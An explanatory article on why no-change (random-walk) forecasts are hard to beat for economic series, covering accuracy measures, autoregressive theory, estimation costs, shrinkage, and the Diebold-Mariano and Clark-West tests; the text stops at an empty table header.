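# No-change forecasts: why "tomorrow will be like today" is so hard to beat for economic and social outcomes

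## What is a no-change forecast?

A no-change forecast is a prediction that future values of a series will equal its latest one. If unemployment was 5.2 per cent last month, the no-change forecast is 5.2 per cent for this month and every later month, until a new figure comes out. It is also called the naive forecast, the persistence forecast or the random-walk forecast. Forecasters use it mostly as a benchmark for judging other forecasts, and seldom as their own view of the future. Economists have tested their models against it since 1951. Elaborate models and experienced experts have often failed to beat it for exchange rates, inflation, trends in public opinion, war deaths and many other outcomes.

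A no-change forecast needs no theory, no estimation and no data beyond the latest figure, so anyone who follows the series already has it. A model or expert whose forecasts are no more accurate therefore gives users no gain in accuracy. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* concludes that a new method that cannot beat such simple alternatives is "not worth considering".

In symbols, let y(t) be the value of the series in period t and f(t+h) the forecast, made in period t, of the value h periods later. The number h is the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast looks. The no-change forecast is

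f(t+h) = y(t)

at every horizon. Its error is what happened minus what it predicted, y(t+h) − y(t), and that is simply the change in the series over those h periods. So the no-change forecast misses by exactly as much as the world moves, and a rival can beat it only by predicting some part of the movement.

Lunsford and West (2023), in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, point out that when you add up the errors from a run of one-step no-change forecasts, every intermediate value cancels, leaving the last value minus the first. If the series ends near where it began, the average error (the bias) is close to zero, however much the series moved in between. Forecasts with low bias can still have large errors, as their simulations show below.

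### The random walk

A random walk is a series whose every change is unpredictable:

y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is a random step that averages zero and has no connection with earlier steps. Nothing known today helps to tell whether the next step will go up or down, so the best possible forecast is the latest value. That is how the forecast came by its other name. Robert Nau, who taught forecasting at Duke University, adds a useful gloss. A flat line of forecasts does not mean that the forecaster expects the series to stand still, Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, explains, only that higher and lower values seem equally likely.

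A no-change forecast is the same at every horizon, but its uncertainty grows with the horizon. The variances of independent steps add up, so the typical error over k steps is √k times the typical error over one. A forecast four periods ahead therefore typically misses by about twice as much as one made one period ahead. Nau illustrates this with the daily dollar-euro rate from January 1999 to August 2009. The daily changes averaged almost nothing (0.00009 dollars) and had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars, with no visible pattern from one day to the next. From a last value of 1.418, the forecast for twenty trading days later is still 1.418, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.350 to 1.486.

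Much of the literature confuses the no-change forecast with the random walk. The no-change forecast is a rule for making predictions, while the random walk is a hypothesis about how the numbers are produced, and the rule can do well even where the hypothesis is false. Suppose unemployment tends to return to a long-run average, but closes only 3 per cent of the gap each month. When it is two points above the average, the best forecast for next month is only 0.06 points below today's figure. To get that small gain, a forecaster must estimate the long-run average and the speed of return from a limited history, and errors in those estimates may outweigh the gain. Lunsford and West acknowledge in a footnote that when a series is nearly a random walk, the no-change forecast may have smaller errors than a model of the right form with estimated parameters.

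The no-change forecast loses its advantage when a series is less persistent. Lunsford and West simulated 1,000 histories of a series in which the correlation between neighbouring values was only about 0.45. The no-change forecast had a lower bias than the fitted model in 73 to 95 per cent of them, depending on the horizon and the estimation method, but its typical error was larger in all 1,000. When a no-change forecast does well, that is therefore evidence that the series is persistent and hard to predict, and somewhat weaker evidence that it is a random walk.

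### Close relatives

Several other forecasts are nearly as simple, and researchers use them as benchmarks too. The formulas for the past-year average and the seasonal forecast assume monthly data.

| Forecast | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No change | f(t+h) = y(t) | the latest value |
| Random walk with drift | f(t+h) = y(t) + h × [y(t) − y(1)] / (t − 1) | the latest value plus the average past change for each period ahead |
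| Seasonal no-change | f(t+h) = y(t+h−12), for h up to 12 | the value in the same month a year earlier |
| Same growth rate | f(t+1) = y(t) × [y(t) / y(t−1)] | the latest percentage change again |
| Average of the past year | f(t+h) = [y(t) + y(t−1) + … + y(t−11)] / 12 | the mean of the last twelve months |
| Historical mean | f(t+h) = [y(1) + y(2) + … + y(t)] / t | the mean of everything so far |

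The no-change forecast uses only the latest observation, while the historical mean gives every past observation equal weight. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, treats these as two extremes, with the average of a recent window in between. One such average, taken over the past year, suits a series whose latest figure contains a lot of one-off noise.

Adding drift makes sense for anything that tends to grow, but drift is hard to estimate. The forecast extends a straight line drawn from the first observation to the last, so it depends on where the data start. In Nau's figures, the S&P 500 share index grew by about 0.57 per cent a month between 1950 and 2009, while the standard deviation of the monthly changes was 4.2 per cent. With that much noise, a forecaster whose data began in 1970 would have estimated a quite different drift from one whose data began in 1980.

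The plain no-change forecast can be very easy to beat for seasonal series. Ice-cream sales in January, for example, are a poor guide to sales in July. *IND-Eval* (2026), a test collection of industrial data, reports that the plain version's errors are on average about 22 per cent larger than the seasonal version's, even though the two versions are identical for five of its nine data sources. A model that beats only the plain version on seasonal data may have learned nothing beyond the seasonal pattern.

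"No change" can also mean that either a level or its growth rate stays the same. Suppose a price index rose from 100 to 104 over the past year, so that inflation is 4 per cent. If the price level does not change, the index will be 104 next year and inflation will be zero. If inflation does not change, the index will rise another 4 per cent to 108.16. Economists who forecast inflation or growth nearly always mean that the rate stays the same. For instance, Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, compares models of Singapore's GDP growth with a random walk in the growth rate, which forecasts that the economy will keep growing at its latest pace. Researchers who study share prices use the opposite convention. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, defines no change as a return of zero, meaning that the price stays the same. Repeating the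 last return would be a different and usually much worse forecast.

### Measuring who did better

A fair comparison tests forecasts out-of-sample, on data that was not used to build them, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any past perfectly and still be useless for predicting the future. The usual procedure is to pick a past date, build the forecast from the data up to that date, compare it with what came next, then move forward one period and repeat.

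The commonest summary of the errors is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. One squares each error, takes the average of the squares, and then takes the square root, which brings the result back into the units of the series. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. The relative RMSE is then

relative RMSE = RMSE of the rival / RMSE of the no-change forecast

and a value below 1 means that the rival did better. At 0.90 its typical error is 10 per cent smaller; at 1.10 it is 10 per cent larger.

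Suppose the unemployment rate over eight months is 5.0, 5.2, 5.6, 5.7, 5.5, 5.6, 6.0 and 6.1 per cent. We can compare the no-change forecast with a momentum rule, which predicts that the rate will repeat its last monthly change, so f(t+1) = y(t) + [y(t) − y(t−1)]. The momentum rule needs two earlier values, so the comparison starts in month 3.

| Month | Actual | No-change forecast | Error | Momentum forecast | Error |
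|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | +0.4 | 5.4 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | +0.1 | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | −0.2 | 5.8 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 5.5 | +0.1 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 5.6 | +0.4 | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | +0.1 | 6.4 | −0.3 |

The squared errors of the no-change forecast sum to 0.39. Dividing by six gives 0.065, and the square root of that is the RMSE, 0.255 points. For the momentum rule, the sum is 0.49 and the RMSE is 0.286. The relative RMSE is 0.286 / 0.255 = 1.12, so the momentum rule's typical error is 12 per cent larger. The momentum rule got the direction of change right in four of the six months, and its errors average almost zero, whereas the no-change forecast was on average 0.15 points too low. The momentum rule still had the larger RMSE because it overshot.

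A milder rule, which carries over only half of last month's change, would have had an RMSE of 0.236 and a ratio of 0.93. But the half was chosen after looking at all eight months, so the rule can only be judged on new data. Even then, a ratio slightly below 1 may be luck, so researchers also test for statistical significance.

The relative RMSE is a form of Theil's U, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. According to RDocumentation, Theil used the letter U for two different measures, one in 1958 and another in 1966. The later measure, often written U2, is the relevant one here, and a no-change forecast scores exactly 1 on it. Readers should also check the denominator of any published ratio, because it may not be the error of a no-change forecast. *MACROCAST* (2026), a forecasting model for the American economy, reports its errors relative to an AR(1), a small statistical model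 that predicts each value from the one before with estimated coefficients. A ratio of 0.9 against an AR(1) therefore does not mean that the model's error is 0.9 times that of a no-change forecast.

Accuracy measures that leave out the benchmark can mislead. Upadhyay used several large pre-trained neural networks to forecast American share-index futures and found that the correlation between predicted and actual price levels was above 0.9996 for each. The no-change forecast had an even higher correlation. Prices move little from one moment to the next compared with how far they range over months, so any forecast that stays close to the latest price will track the actual series almost perfectly. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, simulated data in which the target was a random walk, so that no model could truly beat a no-change forecast, and trained ten models on each data set. Picking the best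 of the ten by its score on the test data, and reporting that score, produced a false claim of success in 32 per cent of the data sets. Choosing the model beforehand and then testing it against a naive benchmark cut the figure to between 0 and 1 per cent.

The RMSE is in the units of the series, so one cannot average it over, say, wheat prices and birth rates. Percentage errors avoid the problem of units but break down when the series contains zeros. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to deal with both difficulties:

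MASE = average size of the forecast errors / average size of the one-period changes in the earlier data

Both averages ignore plus and minus signs. The denominator is the average error that one-step no-change forecasts would have made on the data used to build the model, so a MASE of 2 means errors about twice that large. A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the no-change forecast over the same horizon, because the denominator measures errors only one period ahead. If the series is a random walk and the horizon is four periods, the no-change forecast itself will have a MASE of about 2.

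### The rivals

There are three kinds of alternative to a no-change forecast. One uses a structural model, whose equations state causes, such as unemployment driving inflation or interest rates driving the exchange rate. Forecasters can use the model to explain a forecast and to estimate what would happen if policy changed. But they must usually forecast the causes as well. If they derive next year's inflation from next year's unemployment, the accuracy of the inflation forecast depends on how accurately they forecast unemployment.

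A statistical model finds patterns in past data without assuming what causes them. The AR(1) is about the smallest example. Among the largest are machine-learning systems with millions of adjustable numbers, including the neural networks in Upadhyay's test. Developers train these networks on large collections of unrelated series before anyone applies them to a new one.

People make judgemental forecasts by weighing evidence, with or without a model. These forecasts include surveys of professional economists' expectations, predictions by political scientists and regional specialists, and the pooled guesses of large crowds. In practice, judgemental and model-based forecasts overlap. Central banks, for example, run structural models, and their staff then adjust the output by hand.

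## How much better could even a perfect model do?

A forecaster who knows exactly what process generates a series has nothing to estimate. But if the series is persistent, even this forecaster's short-term errors will be nearly as large as those of a no-change forecast.

A first-order autoregression shows this most simply. It is the process that an AR(1) model assumes:

y(t) = μ + φ × [y(t−1) − μ] + e(t)

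Here μ is the long-run mean, e(t) is a random shock that averages zero and is unrelated to the past, and φ is the share of any gap from the mean that remains in the next period. If an unemployment rate closes 3 per cent of the gap each month, φ = 0.97. If φ = 1, the series has no tendency to return to a mean and is a random walk. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given distance apart stay the same over time. In all the examples below, φ lies between 0 and 1.

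### The most a model can gain

After h periods a share φ^h of today's gap remains, so the best forecast is

f(t+h) = μ + φ^h × [y(t) − μ] = φ^h × y(t) + (1 − φ^h) × μ

This forecast is a weighted average of the latest value and the long-run mean, with more weight on the mean as the horizon lengthens. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) uses the same average as a benchmark, with the correlation between values h periods apart as the weight on the latest value. In a first-order autoregression, that correlation is φ^h.

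Let V be the variance of the series. The value h periods ahead equals the best forecast plus the effect of the shocks in between. The forecast has variance φ^(2h) × V, and the shocks, which have no connection with it, must account for the rest:

error variance of the true model = V × (1 − φ^(2h))

The error of the no-change forecast is y(t+h) − y(t). The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is φ^h × V:

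error variance of no change = V + V − 2 × φ^h × V = 2V × (1 − φ^h)

Since 1 − φ^(2h) equals (1 − φ^h) × (1 + φ^h), the true model's error variance is (1 + φ^h) / 2 times that of the no-change forecast, and its relative RMSE is the square root of (1 + φ^h) / 2. The table shows how far the true model's RMSE falls below that of the no-change forecast.

| φ | 1 period ahead | 4 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead |
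|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13.4% | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| 0.80 | 5.1% | 16.0% | 26.9% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% | 9.0% | 19.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 12.2% |
| 0.97 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Many economic series belong near the bottom of the table. Diebold and Kilian's *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (1999) reports that estimates of φ are typically above 0.97 for quarterly macroeconomic data and above 0.99 for monthly data.

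If an unemployment rate has φ = 0.95 and monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the true model's RMSE one month ahead would be 0.200 points, only slightly below the no-change forecast's 0.203.

The gain grows with the horizon but cannot exceed about 29 per cent as long as φ is positive. Far ahead, the latest value no longer helps predict the outcome. The true model then forecasts the mean, with error variance V, while the no-change forecast has error variance 2V because today's random departure from the mean adds to the future one. Even the true model is not accurate in absolute terms at long horizons. At φ = 0.95 and twelve periods ahead, its RMSE is 84 per cent of the standard deviation of the series, and that standard deviation is the RMSE of always predicting the mean.

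These limits apply to forecasts that use only the series' own past. A forecaster with other information, such as firms' announced layoffs, might predict part of the next shock. Predicting a fifth of the variance of the shocks would cut the one-step RMSE by about another 11 per cent. When φ = 0.95, that is about eight times the reduction from knowing μ and φ exactly. So for a persistent series, a forecast can beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin at short horizons only if it uses advance information about the shocks.

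### When the historical mean is a better benchmark

If the forecaster knows the mean, forecasting it every time gives an error variance of V. The no-change forecast has an error variance of 2V × (1 − φ^h), which is larger whenever φ^h is below 0.5. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, says that meteorologists worked out around 1960 when each forecast is better, and complains that the result had had little effect on how they judged forecasts. With φ = 0.95, the mean becomes more accurate than the no-change forecast at 14 periods ahead, and with φ = 0.97 at 23. With φ below 0.5, it is more accurate from the first period.

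Quarterly GDP growth falls into this last group. Lunsford and West (2023) report a correlation of 0.39 between growth in American GDP per head in one quarter and the next. If growth follows a first-order autoregression with that coefficient, the no-change forecast has an RMSE about 10 per cent larger than that of the historical mean. A model whose RMSE is 0.90 times that of the no-change forecast is therefore no better than forecasting average growth every quarter.

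Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, estimated φ for ten kinds of annual series in 7 to 18 countries each. Most of the series run from the 1870s to 2020. The table gives their median estimates for eight of the ten kinds. The other two columns come from the formulas above, assuming each series is a first-order autoregression with that coefficient.

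| Annual series | Median estimate of φ | Most the true model could gain on no change, one year ahead | Better simple forecast, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 0.10 | 26% | mean |
| GDP growth per head | 0.24 | 21% | mean |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.62 | 10% | no change |
| Population growth | 0.81 | 5% | no change |
| Real exchange rate | 0.88 | 3% | no change |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.90 | 3% | no change |
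| Investment as a share of GDP | 0.96 | 1% | no change |
| Long-term interest rate | 1.00 | none | no change |

The same paper tested forecast ranges for the average over the next ten years, each meant to contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time. For interest rates, real exchange rates and investment shares, random-walk ranges contained the outcome 70 per cent of the time in the median series, while ranges around the historical mean did so only 13 per cent of the time. For the less persistent series, random-walk ranges contained the outcome 95 per cent of the time because they were several times too wide. Ranges from an AR(1) did well there, containing it 70 per cent of the time. No method gave reliable ranges fifty years ahead.

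### Low bias without accuracy

Even for a series with little persistence, the no-change forecast's average error, or bias, tends to be closer to zero than a correct model's, as Lunsford and West prove in a 2023 working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. When the no-change errors are added up, the intermediate values cancel, so the bias over P one-step forecasts is the last value minus the first, divided by P. In a stationary series, the typical size of that difference stays about the same as P grows, so the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/P. A correct model's errors do not cancel in this way, and its bias generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√P. For a series with a standard deviation of 1 and φ = 0.45, the typical bias over 100 one-step forecasts is about 0.014 for the no-change forecast and 0.09 for the true model.

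The theorem has three conditions:

- The series must be stationary.
- The forecasts must come from a model of the changes in the series that has no drift and in which the influence of old changes dies away quickly. The no-change forecast is the simplest such model.
- The horizon must stay fixed as the number of forecasts grows. If it grows too, it may grow no faster than the number of forecasts, and the correlations between distant values must fade fast enough to have a finite sum.

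If the horizon remains a constant fraction of the number of forecasts, the bias shrinks no faster than a correct model's.

Lunsford and West checked the result on quarterly American figures for growth in GDP per head, consumer prices, labour productivity and the money supply, forecasting averages over the next 1 to 40 quarters. The no-change forecast had a smaller bias than a fitted autoregression in 84 per cent of 96 comparisons. But it had a smaller RMSE in only one, for GDP growth one quarter ahead in a sample that included the pandemic, and in the median comparison its RMSE was 1.9 times the autoregression's. Low bias helps a user who cares about the average over many forecasts, such as a budget office whose overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

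### What estimation costs

Real forecasters do not know μ and φ, and estimating them adds error. Suppose they fit an AR(1) to T observations by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors in past data. Uncertainty about the level of the series adds about σ²/T to the variance of the one-step error, where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The estimate of φ has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/T. The forecast multiplies the error in this estimate by the current gap from the mean, whose average square is σ²/(1 − φ²), so this adds another σ²/T. Together the two estimates raise the error variance by a fraction of about 2/T.

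The no-change forecast estimates nothing, and its one-step error variance exceeds that of the true model by a fraction (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). The two penalties are equal when

T = 2 × (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

At φ = 0.95 this gives T = 78. With fewer observations, a forecaster who fits the correct model will do worse on average than one who repeats the latest value. The break-even sample is about 38 observations at φ = 0.90, 131 at φ = 0.97 and 398 at φ = 0.99. For monthly data, 398 observations are 33 years, and structural breaks make it unlikely that the process would stay the same for that long.

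The rule is an approximation, but simulations roughly agree with it. *The Out-of-sample Performance of an Exact Median-Unbiased Estimator* (Medel and Pincheira, 2015) simulates first-order autoregressions and compares fitted models with the no-change forecast. At φ = 0.95 and one step ahead, the no-change forecast was more accurate with 50 observations. With 100 observations the two were almost level, with the model slightly better when the shocks followed a bell curve and slightly worse when extreme shocks were more common. At φ = 0.99 the no-change forecast was more accurate even with 200 observations.

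The 2/T approximation is least accurate near a random walk, where the loss from estimation is larger. Least squares tends to put φ too low when the true value is near 1 and the sample is short. In Medel and Pincheira's simulations, the typical shortfall reached almost 0.1 with 50 observations and φ = 0.99. A fitted φ of about 0.89 implies that the series will close 11 per cent of its gap next period, when the true expected figure is 1 per cent. Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, calculated the loss for a model that also includes a time trend, making three coefficients in all. Far from a random walk the loss is about 3/T, or 1/T per coefficient, but at a random walk it reaches 7.3/T. By Hansen's measure, which averages errors over the sample used for fitting, the break-even sample at φ = 0.95 is about 170 observations, roughly twice what 1/T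 per coefficient would give.

A fitted model can do much worse at longer horizons. Diebold and Kilian simulated 20,000 histories of a trending series for each combination of φ and sample size, and forecast up to 100 periods ahead. In small samples the estimate of φ sometimes came out above 1. The fitted model then forecasts that any departure from the trend will grow exponentially, and a few wildly wrong forecasts dominate its average squared error. Diebold and Kilian compared it with a random walk with drift, which they liken to insurance because it protects against very large errors when the sample is small and the series is highly persistent. In large samples the random walk can do much worse than the fitted model, with nearly twice the average squared error at long horizons when φ = 0.90.

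The no-change forecast offers similar protection. *Forecasting with a Random Walk* (Pincheira and Medel, 2016) shows that its average squared error for a stationary series has an upper limit at every horizon. From the formula above, that limit is 2V when neighbouring and distant values are positively correlated. A no-change forecast can be poor, but it never leaves the range of values the series has already taken.

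### Why good models lean towards a random walk

A forecaster can compromise between fitting φ freely and fixing it at 1 by using shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate part of the way towards a value chosen beforehand. For persistent series that value is usually 1, which makes the model a random walk. Shrinkage adds a slight systematic error but greatly reduces the error that comes from estimation.

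Hansen averages the forecasts of two models, one fitted freely and one that imposes a random walk, usually with drift. The weight on the free model depends on F, a statistic that measures how much better it fits past data:

weight on the free model = 1 − 2/F if F is above 2, and zero otherwise

The two models get equal weight when F = 4, and the free model gets 80 per cent of the weight when F = 10. Throughout the range Hansen examined, the average had a lower expected error than the free model. Even at φ = 0.90 with 200 observations, well away from a random walk, the average's estimation error was about 15 per cent lower than the free model's.

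An older approach is to test statistically for a random walk and use whichever model the test favours. Diebold and Kilian recommend this over always assuming a random walk and, for highly persistent series, over always fitting the model freely. Hansen found that it did badly over most of the range between the two extremes, because the test is often wrong and its result switches the forecaster entirely from one model to the other. They disagree partly because Hansen studied only forecasts one step ahead, whereas Diebold and Kilian were interested mainly in long horizons, where a wrong model does more damage. Averaging the two models' forecasts avoids the abrupt switch. Medel and Pincheira found that even an equal-weighted average of a no-change forecast and an AR(1) forecast, with φ corrected for its downward bias, did well when φ was close to 1.

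Shrinkage matters more for larger models. A vector autoregression predicts several series at once from the past values of all of them. With seven series and four past quarters of each, every equation has 29 coefficients. If each coefficient adds 1/T to the error variance, then with forty years of quarterly data the error variance rises by 18 per cent and the RMSE by about 9 per cent. This loss is larger than the gain the true model could achieve one step ahead on any series with φ above about 0.66.

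Robert Litterman, Christopher Sims and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis addressed this problem around 1980 with what economists now call the Minnesota prior. A prior is a starting assumption that the data can revise. This one gives each series a coefficient of 1 on its own latest value and 0 on everything else, so the model starts as a set of random walks. The fitted coefficients move far from those values only when the evidence is strong, and the prior holds the coefficients on older quarters closest to zero. For series that are already growth rates, forecasters often start the first coefficient at 0 instead, which pulls the forecast towards the historical mean.

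Forecasts from such a model stay close to no change unless the data strongly support a different forecast. They will seldom be much less accurate than a no-change forecast, but where φ is high they will seldom be more than a few per cent better, and it takes many forecasts to tell a gain of that size from luck.

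## How can one tell whether a model has really won?

One of two forecasting methods will have the lower RMSE on any finite set of forecasts, even if both are equally accurate in the long run. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines two forecasts of American inflation, one from a survey of professionals and one from bond prices, with average squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey's lower error could be due to chance.

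### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for luck in 1995. It starts from the difference between the two squared errors at each date, the loss difference:

d(t) = (error of the no-change forecast)² − (error of the rival)²

A positive d(t) means that the rival did better at that date. The researcher averages d(t) over all P forecasts, estimates the standard error of that average, and divides one by the other:

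DM = average of d / standard error of the average

If the two forecasts are equally accurate and P is large, DM behaves like a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It would then exceed 1.645 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so 1.645 is the usual threshold for a rival's win.

In the unemployment example, the momentum rule's loss differences over six months were +0.12, −0.08, −0.05, −0.08, +0.07 and −0.08. They average −0.017 and have a standard deviation of 0.089, so the standard error is 0.089/√6 = 0.036 and DM is −0.46. The rule's RMSE was 12 per cent larger than that of the no-change forecast, but with only six forecasts that gap could easily be luck.

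Forecasts more than one period ahead need a correction. A twelve-month forecast made in January and another made in February share eleven months of shocks, so their errors tend to be large or small together. Sixty such forecasts, one a month, cover only about five separate years. The standard error has to include the covariances between neighbouring loss differences:

standard error² = [γ(0) + 2γ(1) + … + 2γ(h−1)] / P

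where γ(k) is the covariance between loss differences k periods apart and h is the horizon. The sum stops at h−1 because the errors of good forecasts h periods ahead overlap no further than that. Many researchers use the Newey-West version, which gives the more distant covariances less weight and so cannot produce a negative variance. Leaving the covariances out usually makes the standard error too small and the winner look more convincing than it is.

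The Diebold-Mariano test uses only the forecast errors, so it works for surveys, market prices and expert judgement as well as for models. It assumes only that the mean, variance and covariances of the loss difference stay the same over time. Diebold stresses that the test compares forecasts, and complains that much of the later literature has used it to compare models. Diebold argues that a more efficient way to decide which model describes the data better is to fit both on all the data and penalise the larger one for its extra coefficients, because an out-of-sample test leaves out part of the data when fitting. Out-of-sample comparisons remain useful for showing how well forecasts did in particular periods.

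### Models that contain the random walk

Most models that compete with a no-change forecast contain it as a special case. Suppose a model predicts the next change in a series as g = a + b × x, where x is some economic variable. If a and b are both zero, the model is a random walk and predicts no change. Econometricians say that the larger model nests the random walk.

Write Δ for the actual change. The no-change forecast's error is Δ and the model's error is Δ − g, so

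d = Δ² − (Δ − g)² = 2Δg − g²

If the series really is a random walk, Δ is unpredictable and the term 2Δg averages zero. But estimates of a and b are never exactly zero, so g² is positive and d is negative on average. A model with a useless extra variable should therefore lose, and a researcher who applies the ordinary Diebold-Mariano threshold will hardly ever find that the variable helps. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, ran 48 sets of simulations with useless extra variables, using a threshold that should have given false wins 10 per cent of the time. The median rate of false wins was 0.8 per cent.

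Clark and West correct for this by adding back the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Against a no-change forecast that gap is g, so what remains is

adjusted loss difference = d + g² = 2Δg

The test then checks whether predicted and actual changes tend to have the same sign, with large changes counting for more. As before, one divides the average by its standard error and compares the result with 1.645, or with 1.282 for a 10 per cent test. In the same simulations the median rate of false wins rose to 8 per cent, close to the intended 10. The adjusted test also found real effects more often. When the larger model's true average squared error was about 5 per cent lower, it did so in 19 per cent of simulations with 360 forecasts, against 3 per cent for the unadjusted test.

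A significant Clark-West result does not mean that the model's forecasts were more accurate. Clark and West, for example, forecast American GDP growth from 1985 to 2004 with an AR(1) and with a larger model that added an index of economic activity. When they re-estimated both models on a moving window of data, the larger one had the higher average squared error, 3.93 against 3.89, yet its Clark-West statistic was 2.07, which is significant. The index contained information about growth, but a forecaster would have done slightly worse with the estimated larger model than by leaving the index out. The momentum rule, which overshot, had a similar flaw. Its average 2Δg was +0.053, but its average g² was 0.070.

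The Clark-West test can also err in the other direction, by indicating false wins. In Gogas's simulations with 60 test forecasts, it detected a strong signal in 85 per cent of data sets, compared with 36 per cent for the Diebold-Mariano test. But when the target and predictors were unrelated random walks, it indicated a false win in 13 per cent of data sets at the nominal 5 per cent level. The relative RMSE and the Diebold-Mariano test are more useful for choosing a forecast, while the Clark-West test helps show whether a variable carries any information at all.

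### How many forecasts does it take?

If a series follows a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.95, a forecaster who knows the true process has a one-step-ahead RMSE 1.3 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast. The Diebold-Mariano test needs a very long record to detect a gain this small.

Let the shocks e have variance 1. The true model predicts a change g equal to −0.05 times the gap from the mean, and the average of g² is (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) = 0.0256. The actual change is Δ = g + e, so the loss difference is

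d = 2Δg − g² = 2eg + g²

Its mean is 0.0256. If the shocks follow a bell curve, its variance is 4 × 0.0256 + 2 × 0.0256² = 0.104, which makes its standard deviation 0.322. After P forecasts the expected test statistic is

√P × 0.0256 / 0.322 = 0.080 × √P

which reaches 1.645 when P is roughly 430. Even then the forecaster has only about an even chance of a significant result. For an 80 per cent chance, the expected statistic must be 0.84 higher, at 2.49, and that takes roughly 980 forecasts, or more than 80 years of monthly data. The calculation treats loss differences as unrelated over time. In this process they have a weak negative correlation, so the second figure is somewhat too high, but the true one is still several hundred months. A real forecaster, who must estimate μ and φ, would have a smaller gain to detect.

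By the same arithmetic, twenty years of monthly forecasts give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if the true relative RMSE is about 0.95 or lower. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating pairs of forecast errors with different degrees of correlation. A 20 per cent cut in average squared error, or about 11 per cent in RMSE, typically needed more than 100 forecasts to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Smaller improvements were detectable when the two sets of errors were closely correlated. With 80 forecasts and uncorrelated errors, one model's average squared error had to be 1.45 times the other's to be significant, but with a correlation of 0.9, 1.18 times was enough.

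Many published comparisons use fewer than 100 forecasts. A model that doesn't beat the no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin in so small a sample may still be slightly better. A large, significant win in such a sample is suspect when theory allows a gain of only a few per cent.

A model may forecast well in one decade and badly in the next, and its average accuracy over a long record will hide the change. *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) proposes two tests for this. The Fluctuation test calculates a test statistic over a moving window of forecasts and compares its path with a threshold that allows for the many windows. The window must be a sizeable part of the sample, because short windows make the test's error rates unreliable. The One-Time Reversal test looks for a single date at which the better forecast changed. The paper applies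 both tests to models that explain exchange rates by money and income. In a later review, Rossi points out that a model's coefficients can shift without changing its relative accuracy, and vice versa, so she advises researchers to test the forecasts directly instead of looking for breaks in the model.

### Which no-change forecast?

Many published series are averages. The March figure for an exchange rate or an oil price is often the mean of about 21 daily prices. At the end of March, a forecaster can make a no-change forecast of April's average by repeating either March's average or the price on the last trading day. If daily prices follow a random walk, the last price is far more accurate.

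Let each month have n trading days and each daily step have variance σ². April's first step affects all n of April's prices, so it enters the April average with weight n/n. The second enters with weight (n−1)/n, and so on down to 1/n for the last. The error variance of the last-price forecast is therefore

σ²/n² × (1² + 2² + … + n²) = σ² × (n+1)(2n+1) / (6n)

which is 7.51σ² when n = 21. March's average has a further error because it lags behind the last price. March's final step affects only one of the n prices, so the average misses (n−1)/n of it; it misses (n−2)/n of the step before, and so on. This adds

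σ²/n² × (1² + 2² + … + (n−1)²) = σ² × (n−1)(2n−1) / (6n)

or 6.51σ². Steps in March and April are unrelated, so the two variances add up to 14.02σ². The last price thus has 0.54 times the squared error of the month's average, and 0.73 times its RMSE. The advantage fades at longer horizons, to 0.94 at three months and 0.99 at twelve.

Averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes in the averages correlated, because a step late in March affects both the change from February to March and the change from March to April. For averages of n days, the correlation is (n² − 1) / [2(2n² + 1)], or almost exactly 0.25 for 21 days. A model that uses this correlation will have an RMSE about 3 per cent lower than a forecast that repeats the month's average, even though nobody can predict the daily changes. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden,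 2020) sets out this derivation and traces the effect to *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960).

*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, a December 2025 discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, surveys 19 studies of monthly or quarterly average rates against a basket of currencies and 18 of average rates between two currencies. All of them used the period's average as the no-change forecast. The problem does not affect the 101 studies of ordinary two-currency rates on a particular day, which used the matching daily rate as the benchmark.

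The paper then forecast monthly average exchange rates one month ahead for 83 countries from January 2004 to September 2022. In the table, a bilateral rate is the rate against the US dollar, an effective rate is a trade-weighted average against many currencies, and a real rate also adjusts for price levels. The last two columns give the highest share of countries in which any of six simple models won significantly.

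| Exchange rate | RMSE of end-of-month price relative to month's average (median country) | Models beat the month's average | Models beat the end-of-month price |
|---|---|---|---|
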